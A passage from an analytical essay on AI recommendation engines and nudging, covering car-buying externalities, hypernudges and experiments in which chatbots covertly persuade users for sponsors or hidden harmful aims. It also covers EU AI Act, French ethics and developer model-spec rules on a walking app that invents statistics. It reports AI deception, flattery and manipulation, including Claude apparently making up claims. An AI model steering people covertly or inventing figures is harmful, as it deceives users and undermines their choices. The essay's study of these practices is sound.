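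If the engine also counts climate damage, an externality, it ranks the electric car first. But the buyer would then pay $400 more to spare other people $700 of damage. Someone who prefers the hybrid isn't mistaken about their own interests, so the buyer's welfare can't justify this second correction. The justification would have to be that the buyer ought to avoid harming others.

Sunstein suggests that an engine could include externalities by default or only on request, and could show the rankings with and without them. Showing both is better, since it would be false to label the electric car "best for you". Economists usually prefer to tax externalities. A tax of $100 per ton would make the last row a cost to the buyer, so an engine that considered only the buyer's interests would also recommend the electric car. Without the tax, a buyer who follows a recommendation to choose the electric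 car is in effect donating $400.

The first correction depends on whether the buyer is making a mistake. Sunstein (2023) points out that governments face the same question, because they can count drivers' fuel savings as a benefit of efficiency rules only if drivers would otherwise choose badly. These savings made up $529 billion of the $633 billion in benefits the Obama administration projected for its rules. Evidence that drivers choose badly is mixed. Some studies find that buyers respond to petrol prices, and that telling them more about fuel economy doesn't change which car they buy. Another finds that many people reject hybrids that would save them money, even when the hybrids have no obvious drawback.

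### A bias or a preference?

Suppose two buyers refuse the hybrid. One hasn't thought about fuel. The other is paying 25 percent interest on a credit card and has calculated that the future saving is worth only about $2,900 today, less than the extra $3,000 the hybrid costs. Only the first buyer has made a mistake, but an engine with no data beyond their choices can't distinguish between them.

This is a small case of a problem Hayek raised about central planning. Hayek thought that prices bring together scattered information and tastes that no planner could collect, as Sunstein (2021) explains in *Hayekian behavioral economics*. Rizzo and Whitman (2021) reply in *The unsolved Hayekian knowledge problem in behavioral economics* that the problem remains unsolved for planners who want to correct people's biases. An AI may know far more about a buyer than a government does, but a record of purchases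 still doesn't show which ones the buyer would defend.

Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* adds that the engine ends up deciding what counts as a bias. Its recommendations also shape what people later want, so it may seem to understand them better each year partly because they have become more like its model of them.

The best reply is that an engine can ask people about their circumstances. A question about debts would distinguish the two buyers, and showing someone a fuel bill doesn't require a theory of how they should live. This works well when people lack facts but less well for present bias, because an engine that tells people they care too little about the future needs a standard for how much they should care. Sunstein openly assumes that people should count their future selves' welfare as their own.

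A buyer who has seen the ten-year costs and still wants the petrol car has given fairly good evidence of a preference. The engine might ask once whether they have overlooked something, but requiring extra clicks after that would punish them for disagreeing. Uncertainty about people's values therefore favours a mild engine over a moderate one.

### Nudges that adjust to each person

A printed fuel label looks the same to everyone, so journalists and rival companies can check it. Software might show one car buyer the monthly payments and tell another what the neighbours drive, then change its approach if either hesitates. The legal scholar Karen Yeung (2016) called this kind of influence a "hypernudge". *‘Hypernudge’* is about systems that use patterns in large amounts of data to guide people's attention and decisions in the direction the designer prefers.

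Mills and Sætra (2022), in *The autonomous choice architect*, explain how a machine can steer people's choices. Someone gives it an objective and a set of possible designs, and it selects the one it predicts will work best on a particular person. Facebook's news feed, for example, chose about 300 posts a day for each user from around 1,500. Mills and Sætra worry that automation makes it harder to see who is influencing whom, but they insist that the people who build and control the system remain responsible.

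For most of the article, they call a nudge effective if it gets a large share of people to choose the encouraged option, whether or not those people end up better off. An engine with that objective could score higher on this measure every week while selling people worse cars.

Defenders can answer that personalisation lets an engine leave some people alone, such as households that don't want energy reports. Sunstein and Bar-Gill (2026), in *Algorithmic Harm*, argue that personalisation can both help and harm consumers, and that unsophisticated ones are especially vulnerable. But the defence justifies a hypernudge only in fitting the recommendation to the buyer's mileage and budget, not in trying one tactic after another until the buyer gives in. An engine can do the first without the second.

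It is also unclear how much more influence an assistant gains by constantly adjusting its advice to each person. In the Beijing dormitories, the advantage of personal advice stopped growing after the second round. In Google DeepMind's trial, people at first reported following a personalised chatbot less than a plain one.

### Losing practice at choosing

The Cosmos Institute's main objection is that relying on an engine, even one that is always right, can weaken a person's judgement. Mill compared judgement to a muscle that grows stronger with use. A buyer who accepts the recommended hybrid gets a good car but doesn't practise weighing cost against comfort or working out what matters to them. If engines make every important decision for a decade, the buyer can still opt out but may no longer be able to choose well alone. They would then also be easy to mislead with an engine designed to deceive.

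As evidence, Cosmos Institute cites a study of high-school students who used ChatGPT. They scored 48 percent higher on practice work but 17 percent lower on exams taken without it. That is a good reason to worry about learning, since the practice was meant to teach the skill the exam tested. It applies less to buying a car, which most people do only every few years and get little practice from. They could spend the time an assistant saves them on decisions they care about more.

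Sunstein had already conceded part of the point in *Choosing not to choose*, where he acknowledges that learning, and developing one's own values, can be reasons to make people choose for themselves. He also notes that forcing a choice on someone who would rather delegate it can itself be paternalistic. An engine could reduce the risk by asking buyers to rank their priorities before it shows a recommendation. The objection is much stronger for choices that express what someone values, such as whether to end a friendship, than it is for cars.

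Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used AI to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week of December 2025. Among other things, they looked for "value judgment distortion potential", meaning that users were delegating moral judgements to the assistant. In moderate cases, the assistant becomes an arbiter of right and wrong, for instance when a user asks whether they are a good person. In severe cases, users systematically hand over their moral judgement.

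The severe form appeared in between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. Some assistants called the user's relatives or partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the user what to do about the relationship. In about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, the researchers found at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion. This figure also includes false beliefs and delegated actions, so it isn't the rate at which assistants acted as moral arbiters.

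"Potential" is an important qualification, because a transcript seldom shows what a user really values. The researchers found no case in which someone had actually adopted a moral judgement at odds with their own values. They found signs of people acting against their values in 0.018 percent of conversations, including some who regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted. A common expression of regret was "it wasn't me". Both figures are probably too low, since people who regret taking advice may not come back to say so.

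The study examined single conversations, so it can't show whether anyone's judgement weakened over the years. It does suggest that market pressure won't prevent the problem. In a separate set of conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received more approval than average.

### An engine that works for someone else

Sunstein recognises that a choice engine's owner may want to exploit people's biases. In 2024, he asked ChatGPT for a manipulative guide to selling an expensive car. It suggested showing buyers even more expensive cars first and quoting the monthly payment instead of the price.

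Salvi and colleagues measured how well assistants can sell for a sponsor. In their e-book experiments, people chose from a real catalogue in which the researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. Some people used a search engine, and the others chatted with one of five leading models. Afterwards, the researchers asked them whether they had noticed any steering and which books the system had promoted. The accuracy score is the share of the books a person named that were sponsored, or zero if they had noticed no steering.

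| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Average accuracy score |
|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, model told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat, model told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

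People choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20 percent of the time, so the search placement had little or no effect. Active persuasion had a large effect, and the choice of model made no significant difference. The warning and labels didn't significantly reduce the effect of persuasion, though a rough 95 percent interval runs from 12 percentage points fewer sponsored choices to one point more. The model lost much of its influence when told to hide its aim, but people still chose sponsored books nearly twice as often as with search.

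People could then keep their book or take $1. Between 30 and 39 percent kept it, with no significant difference between the groups, and Salvi and colleagues conclude that the models had created real conviction. That conclusion is generous, since most people in every group took the dollar. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each persuasion group, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it. The books were sponsored at random, so the experiments show that an assistant can redirect purchases, but not that the buyers got worse books.

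Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, tested whether an assistant's hidden aims changed people's views in conversations about everyday advice. The 1,035 participants asked GPT-4o about subjects such as investing or loneliness. In some groups, the model had secret instructions to serve a harmful aim, such as encouraging risky investments. In others, it had a benign hidden aim or none. Participants rated their agreement with a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the chat.

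Their ratings moved by 15.7 points on average, but this figure ignores direction and includes people whose assistant had no hidden aim. The better evidence is that a harmful aim doubled the *odds* of moving towards the harmful belief, which is less than doubling the probability. If 40 percent of people would otherwise have moved that way, doubling the odds would raise the figure to about 57 percent. The researchers measured beliefs only straight after the chat, so these changes may not have lasted or led anyone to invest.

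Existing tools for detecting manipulative language poorly predicted how far people's beliefs moved. Of nine measures, only a general rating of persuasiveness correlated significantly with the change, and the correlation was weak. A company could therefore remove every sentence that a detector flags without removing much of the influence.

In Salvi's experiments, the assistant was far better than the search page at selling sponsored books. That weakens the defence that this objection applies equally to shops and search engines, which also have interests of their own. Sunstein proposes updating consumer-protection rules, for example by restricting hidden fees and options that are worse in every respect. A more direct remedy is to pay for the choice engine in a way that doesn't depend on what people choose. The experiment with labels suggests that disclosing a sponsor isn't enough.

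### Trusting a machine to have no motives

People may be slow to suspect an engine's owner because they see a machine as having nothing to gain. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes making moral decisions, which people generally don't want AI to do, from *moral compliance*, or upholding a rule that others have already set. In its experiments, people read about a company that had appointed either an AI or a human executive to check that the company met ethical standards.

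| Experiment | People in the analysis | Average rating with AI | With a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athletic shoes, intention to buy | 259 | 4.88 | 4.53 |
| Milk, intention to buy | 203 | 5.14 | 4.64 |
| T-shirts, intention to buy | 193 | 4.86 | 4.48 |
| Banking, appropriateness and intention to use | 299 | 5.24 | 4.21 |

All these differences were statistically significant and were measured on seven-point scales. In the banking experiment, people also suspected the AI less of ulterior motives (3.02 versus 4.36). The researchers think this explains the preference.

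The scenarios made this result likely because they mentioned that executives' pay depended on profits, which gave the human, but not the AI, an obvious reason to overlook a problem. However, the same company had appointed the AI, and Salvi's sponsored assistants show that a program with no desires can still serve its owner's interests. People can evidently recognise this problem when they are told about it. In another experiment, those who read that the AI had previously put profit before ethics rated its ulterior motives at 4.84, compared with 2.89 among those who hadn't read this.

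These participants were also judging how a company policed itself, and they might feel differently about an AI that policed them. However, holding users to a target they set is closer to compliance than to moral decision-making.

### Three grounds for steering

How strongly the objections apply to an assistant that steers people depends largely on whether it serves a goal the user set, the user's interests as someone else sees them, or people the user might harm.

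| Ground | The car | The angry message to the sister | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| A goal the user set | "Keep my ten-year costs as low as you can." | "Don't let me write to her when I'm angry." | The user still holds the goal |
| The user's interests as others see them | Recommends a hybrid to someone who asked only about purchase prices | Proposes a delay in case the user regrets the message | The user is making a mistake by their own standards |
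| Harm to third parties | Recommends an electric car because of its emissions | Objects because the nephew was ill | The harm is real, and serious enough to justify the interference |

A goal that the user set can justify the strongest steering. Someone who has asked for an overnight lock on angry messages can hardly call it an insult to their judgement. But the user who asked for the lock in the morning may demand its removal at night. If they are simply angry again, the assistant should keep the lock on, since they asked for it with such moments in mind. If a sister they want to message is about to board a plane, the facts have changed and the assistant should let them write.

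Other people's judgment of what is good for the user is the weakest reason for steering them, because it leaves the most room for error and for the assistant's owners to serve their own interests. It can justify showing the buyer the ten-year costs, or recommending the hybrid and giving reasons. Making the petrol car harder to buy would require good evidence that this particular buyer is mistaken, which the recommendation engine will seldom have.

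Harm to third parties is the only one of the three that the user's consent doesn't settle. It can justify refusing to write a phishing email. It doesn't follow that an engine should press everyone to buy electric cars. Driving a hybrid does real climate damage, but it is legal, and a company that steered millions of buyers would be making climate policy that nobody had voted for. A government can tax the carbon instead. The angry message to the sister justifies an objection on her behalf, but not a refusal.

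An engine can have more than one of these grounds, and it should tell the user which one supports each recommendation. A buyer can separately check and answer the claims "The hybrid will cost you least" and "The electric car will cost you $400 more but pollute less." If the engine says only "Best for you," the buyer can't tell whether the reason is cost, pollution or a payment from the manufacturer.

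## What public bodies, law and developers allow

Suppose someone asks an app to help them walk for half an hour every day, and by five o'clock they haven't left the house. One assistant writes, "You set yourself a daily walk and haven't had one yet. It's dry until seven, so I think you should go now." Another writes, "Nine out of ten people your age have already had their walk today", a figure it has made up. Either message may get the person out of the door, and the walk will probably do them good, so a rule based only on results wouldn't distinguish between them. A French ethics committee, the EU's lawmakers and the companies behind the models have all written rules that also cover the method, but they differ on which methods are acceptable.

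### French advice on conversational agents

France's national digital ethics committee, CNPEN, studied chatbots at the prime minister's request. Its *Ethical Issues of Conversational Agents* (2021) distinguishes direct manipulation, through false or skewed information, from indirect manipulation, through nudging. The committee considers nudges acceptable in some cases and asks whether they serve the developer, the user or the community. It finds a nudge easier to justify if most users agree that the aim is good for them. But it still considers manipulation morally problematic, however useful, and calls for strict limits.

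The committee gives the example of a chatbot that refuses to order fast food because the user hasn't exercised enough. It asks whether the chatbot should lie that the restaurant has run out or explain the medical reasons. The committee doesn't answer, and it doesn't mention that the chatbot could object and then place the order.

Four of its recommendations bear on a walking app:

| Recommendation | What the committee asks for |
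|---|---|
| 5 | The manufacturer tells users that the chatbot can influence their behaviour and obtains consent, which they can withdraw at any time |
| 6 | The manufacturer tries to prevent malicious manipulation and threats, and users can report unwanted messages |
| 8 | The manufacturer respects the dignity and autonomy of vulnerable users, and patients can't mistake a medical chatbot for a doctor |
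| 9 | Designers study the risk of dependency if the chatbot uses physiological data, and public authorities supervise such systems |

The open assistant can meet all of these if the app explains at set-up that it will urge people to walk. The committee would want more care if the assistant also reads data from a smartwatch. The committee warns that a chatbot's interpretation of body measurements can cause anxiety, and that this effect is likely to be stronger in more vulnerable people.

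The assistant that invents statistics is a clear case of direct manipulation, but none of the committee's recommendations plainly forbids it. The sixth covers malicious manipulation, and this lie is well meant. The fifth requires consent. Users who agree to "motivating messages" haven't agreed to false statistics, and the committee also wants them to know the nature and origin of the messages, so a developer would have a weak argument that they had consented. However, the committee accepts that some white lies do no harm, so its position on a helpful one is uncertain, and its opinion is only advice.

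### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

The ban in Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. Two days later, the European Commission published its interpretation of the ban in *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*. The guidelines are not binding, but they contain the most detailed official examples. The ban applies to an AI system on the market or in use only if all of the following elements are present.

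| Element | Open assistant | Inventing assistant |
|---|---|---|
| A subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique | No | Probably, since it gives false information that influences people |
| Material distortion of behaviour, leading to a decision the person would not otherwise have made | No, even if the person goes out because of the message | Possibly |
| An appreciably impaired ability to make an informed decision | No | Doubtful |
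| Significant harm, actual or reasonably likely | No | No, for a healthy person on an ordinary walk |

Deception can count as a manipulative technique even if nobody intended it. The Commission notes that a model may learn such techniques from its training data or because using them earns it better ratings. It is more lenient about incidental falsehoods if the developer has warned users and built in safeguards, but less so when the system operates in a sensitive area such as health. The maker of a walking app therefore couldn't rely on the defence that language models sometimes make things up.

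The open assistant is using what the Commission calls lawful persuasion. Such persuasion may appeal to emotions as well as reason if the system is open about its aims, gives accurate information and helps people evaluate it. The assistant could therefore remind the person how cheerful they said they felt after Tuesday's walk. The Commission adds that manipulation often benefits the manipulator at the person's expense, but that is a poor test here because the inventing assistant may benefit the user just as much as the open one.

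**Distortion and impaired decision.** Authorities normally consider how the technique would affect an average member of the group it targets, but they can look at one individual if the manipulation is highly personalised. They don't have to wait for the effect to occur. The impairment must be substantial, though, and a person who has heard one false statistic still knows what a walk involves and can still stay at home. The best counterargument is that the Commission's idea of an informed decision includes understanding how the system may affect one's behaviour, which an assistant that invents a statistic conceals.

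**Harm.** The outcome in the example depends on how serious the harm is. The Commission considers bruises and temporary discomfort too minor, and tells authorities to weigh the severity of the harm, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are and whether it is reversible. Its example is a well-being chatbot that exploits users' vulnerabilities to push them into excessive exercise without rest or water. If the developer could expect some users to follow the advice and suffer a heart attack, the ban applies even if the developer never wanted this. The inventing assistant could therefore break the law with the same sentence if it sent people with heart disease out in a heatwave. The open assistant could give equally dangerous advice without breaching the ban, because it uses no prohibited technique. Its developer might still be liable under other laws.

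Article 5(1)(b) separately bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Under this ban, an authority doesn't have to show that the system impaired an informed decision. Suppose the assistant that invents figures sent them mainly to people in their eighties with failing memories, because such people rarely question the figures. The ban would still require significant harm, but a fall is more likely at that age, and the Commission accepts that harm too small to count for most adults may count for vulnerable people. Loneliness isn't a vulnerability under this paragraph, since anyone can be lonely, but paragraph (a) could apply to systems that exploit it.

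National authorities enforce both bans, and anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to them. Companies risk fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission cites the size of these fines as one reason to interpret the bans narrowly.

A practice that the ban doesn't cover may still be illegal. EU consumer law prohibits misleading commercial practices even if they cause no significant harm, but it applies to decisions such as whether to buy something. A false claim that "nine out of ten people your age renewed their subscription" would be an obvious case. The false figure about walking would be harder to bring under this law, at least if the company gains nothing when the person goes out.

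### When a walking coach becomes a medical device

The EU's Medical Device Regulation can apply to an assistant whether or not it manipulates anyone, because the test is the purpose its maker intends. Marsfeldt and colleagues give the example of a wooden stick, which is a food accessory in an ice lolly and a medical device when a doctor uses it to hold down a patient's tongue. A chatbot that recommends a daily walk to the general public for their well-being would usually fall outside the regulation. If its maker offers the same advice to stroke survivors to help them recover movement, the advice may count as therapy.

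What prompts the advice matters as well. The table applies the paper's scheme to a walking app for the general public.

| Prompt | Example | Likelihood of being a medical device |
|---|---|---|
| None; everyone sees the same tip | "Walking is good for your general well-being." | Low |
| A topic the user mentioned | "Rome is a good city to see on foot." | Low to moderate |
| A date or season | "It gets dark early now, so try walking at lunchtime." | Moderate |
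| The user's medical condition | "You have high blood pressure, so don't skip today's walk." | High |
| A prediction from the user's data | "You tend to skip walks after a bad night, so set off early today." | High |

Medical software in the lowest class, Class I, needs technical documentation, but its maker can certify it without outside review. Software in Class IIa or above, which generally includes software that supports decisions about diagnosis or treatment, also needs clinical evidence and an independent body's approval. The AI Act also treats a chatbot in these higher classes as high-risk, which adds duties such as risk management and human oversight.

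None of this depends on whether the assistant is honest, which can produce odd results. If the open assistant cites the user's blood pressure, the best reason for them to walk, it comes closer to being a medical device. The assistant that invents a statistic mentions only other people, so its maker may have less paperwork. Marsfeldt and colleagues also point out that a chatbot that only follows fixed if-then rules isn't AI under the Act. Article 5 therefore wouldn't apply to a developer who typed the false statistic into such a program, even though the user would read the same sentence.

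Two researchers in human-computer interaction drafted these interpretations, which are not legal rulings, and four legal scholars and a stroke clinician reviewed them. The paper goes too far in labelling all six of the manipulative health reminders discussed earlier, including "You should do your exercises now," as leading to exclusion under the AI Act. By the paper's own account, the law requires that significant harm be likely, and a blunt reminder would hardly ever meet that requirement.

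### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's public Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced the version of 29 October 2026, which has five underlying values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises them. Honesty includes being truthful about what the model knows and where it is uncertain, which rules out the made-up statistic. Supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. The open assistant does this by reminding the user of their goal and giving them a reason they can check by looking out of the window.

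OpenAI also wants its models to object at times. *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which covers an earlier version, asked them to help users make their own decisions without steering them towards an agenda. In March 2026, *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* added that, out of respect for human autonomy, models should not pursue the benefit of humanity on their own initiative. The same reasoning would count against a model that urged someone to take walks when they had only asked for a soup recipe.

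The maker of a walking app, by contrast, can tell an OpenAI model to encourage walking, because OpenAI lets developers direct their applications within limits it sets. Users can then direct the model within both OpenAI's and the developer's limits. It is less clear how far a developer may go. In its *Model Spec* (2025), since superseded, OpenAI promised not to allow its models to be used to manipulate people or undermine human autonomy. The same passage mentions mass surveillance and civic participation, which are very different from a small, well-meant lie in a fitness app. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the October version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. He also complains that many of its new examples have such obvious answers that readers learn little from them about hard cases.

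Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, which reproduces the company's announcements, includes some changes that bear on sycophancy. An August 2026 update to the Spec clarified how models should respond when a user's request rests on a false or unsupported premise. In October, OpenAI reduced overly flattering language in GPT-6, but only for signed-out users and those on its Free and Go plans, and in a fallback model for Plus and Pro subscribers. A model that flatters less won't necessarily disagree more, since it can still endorse a bad plan in plain language.

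Anthropic's equivalent is the constitution for its model Claude, a new version of which it published in January 2026. Anthropic holds Claude to a stricter standard of honesty than many people set for themselves, and rules out even the white lies that the French committee would tolerate. Claude should point out when a plan looks mistaken and then respect the user's decision. If a legal activity endangers only the user, Claude should generally lean towards their autonomy. It should not flatter people or try to make them rely on it against their real interests. It may appeal to emotion only when the appeal is accurate and relevant, and it must not exploit psychological weaknesses. Anthropic adds that if Claude would be reluctant to reveal how it is influencing someone, something has probably gone wrong.

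OpenAI and Anthropic would both accept the open assistant and reject the inventing one. OpenAI calls faithfulness to human intent the foundation of its approach, while Anthropic relies more on the model's own values and its concern for the user's long-term well-being. As written, Anthropic's approach gives Claude more reason to raise a worry the user hasn't asked about. The difference may be small in practice, because OpenAI also lists care among its values and expects its models to consider the foreseeable consequences of their actions.

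A published rule is also weak evidence of how a model behaves. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters, says OpenAI admitted that its current models don't yet fully meet the new Spec. Claude, too, went against Anthropic's rule on lying when it apparently invented claims about coffee buyers.

### Influence that is hidden but harmless

The rules conflict most over hidden influence that helps people. The European Commission gives the example of a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques, such as images too brief to notice, to steer people towards a healthier life and help them quit smoking. It says the ban does not cover this chatbot, because the discomfort of quitting is temporary and the health benefits outweigh it. By the same reasoning, a walking app could also use hidden images.

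This result is surprising for a law meant to protect autonomy. The Commission describes subliminal techniques as bypassing people's rational defences. In two of its other examples, a language-learning app and psychological treatment, it relies on people's informed consent to such techniques, but it doesn't mention consent in the smoking example. The examples are legally consistent because the ban covers only techniques that are likely to cause harm, but this means the ban doesn't protect people from secret steering that is unlikely to harm them.

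| Rule | Hidden techniques to help people stop smoking |
|---|---|
| French opinion | Acceptable only with notice and consent |
| AI Act ban | Outside the ban if significant harm is unlikely |
| Medical device rules | Likely to apply if the maker intends the chatbot as treatment |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | Hard to reconcile with helping people to choose for themselves |
| Anthropic's constitution | Fails if the influence bypasses the person's judgement |

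The Commission's reasoning also depends on someone correctly judging what is good for the user. That is easy with smoking. The same reasoning could apply to a chatbot that secretly steered people to exercise more and eat less, but Marsfeldt and colleagues note that even ordinary advice to exercise and eat healthily can be wrong for someone with anorexia. Users who don't know that the chatbot is influencing them can't tell it that they are an exception.

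Some useful influence has to stay hidden for a while. Another of the Commission's examples is security training in which an AI system sends employees imitation phishing emails, which would teach them little if the system announced each one. The employer can tell staff in advance that such tests will happen and explain each one afterwards. A walking app could similarly ask at set-up whether it may time its reminders for when the person is most likely to go out, and let them look up later why a reminder came when it did. This kind of consent wouldn't work for an assistant that invents statistics, because someone who had knowingly agreed to made-up figures would have no reason to believe that nine out of ten people had been for a walk.
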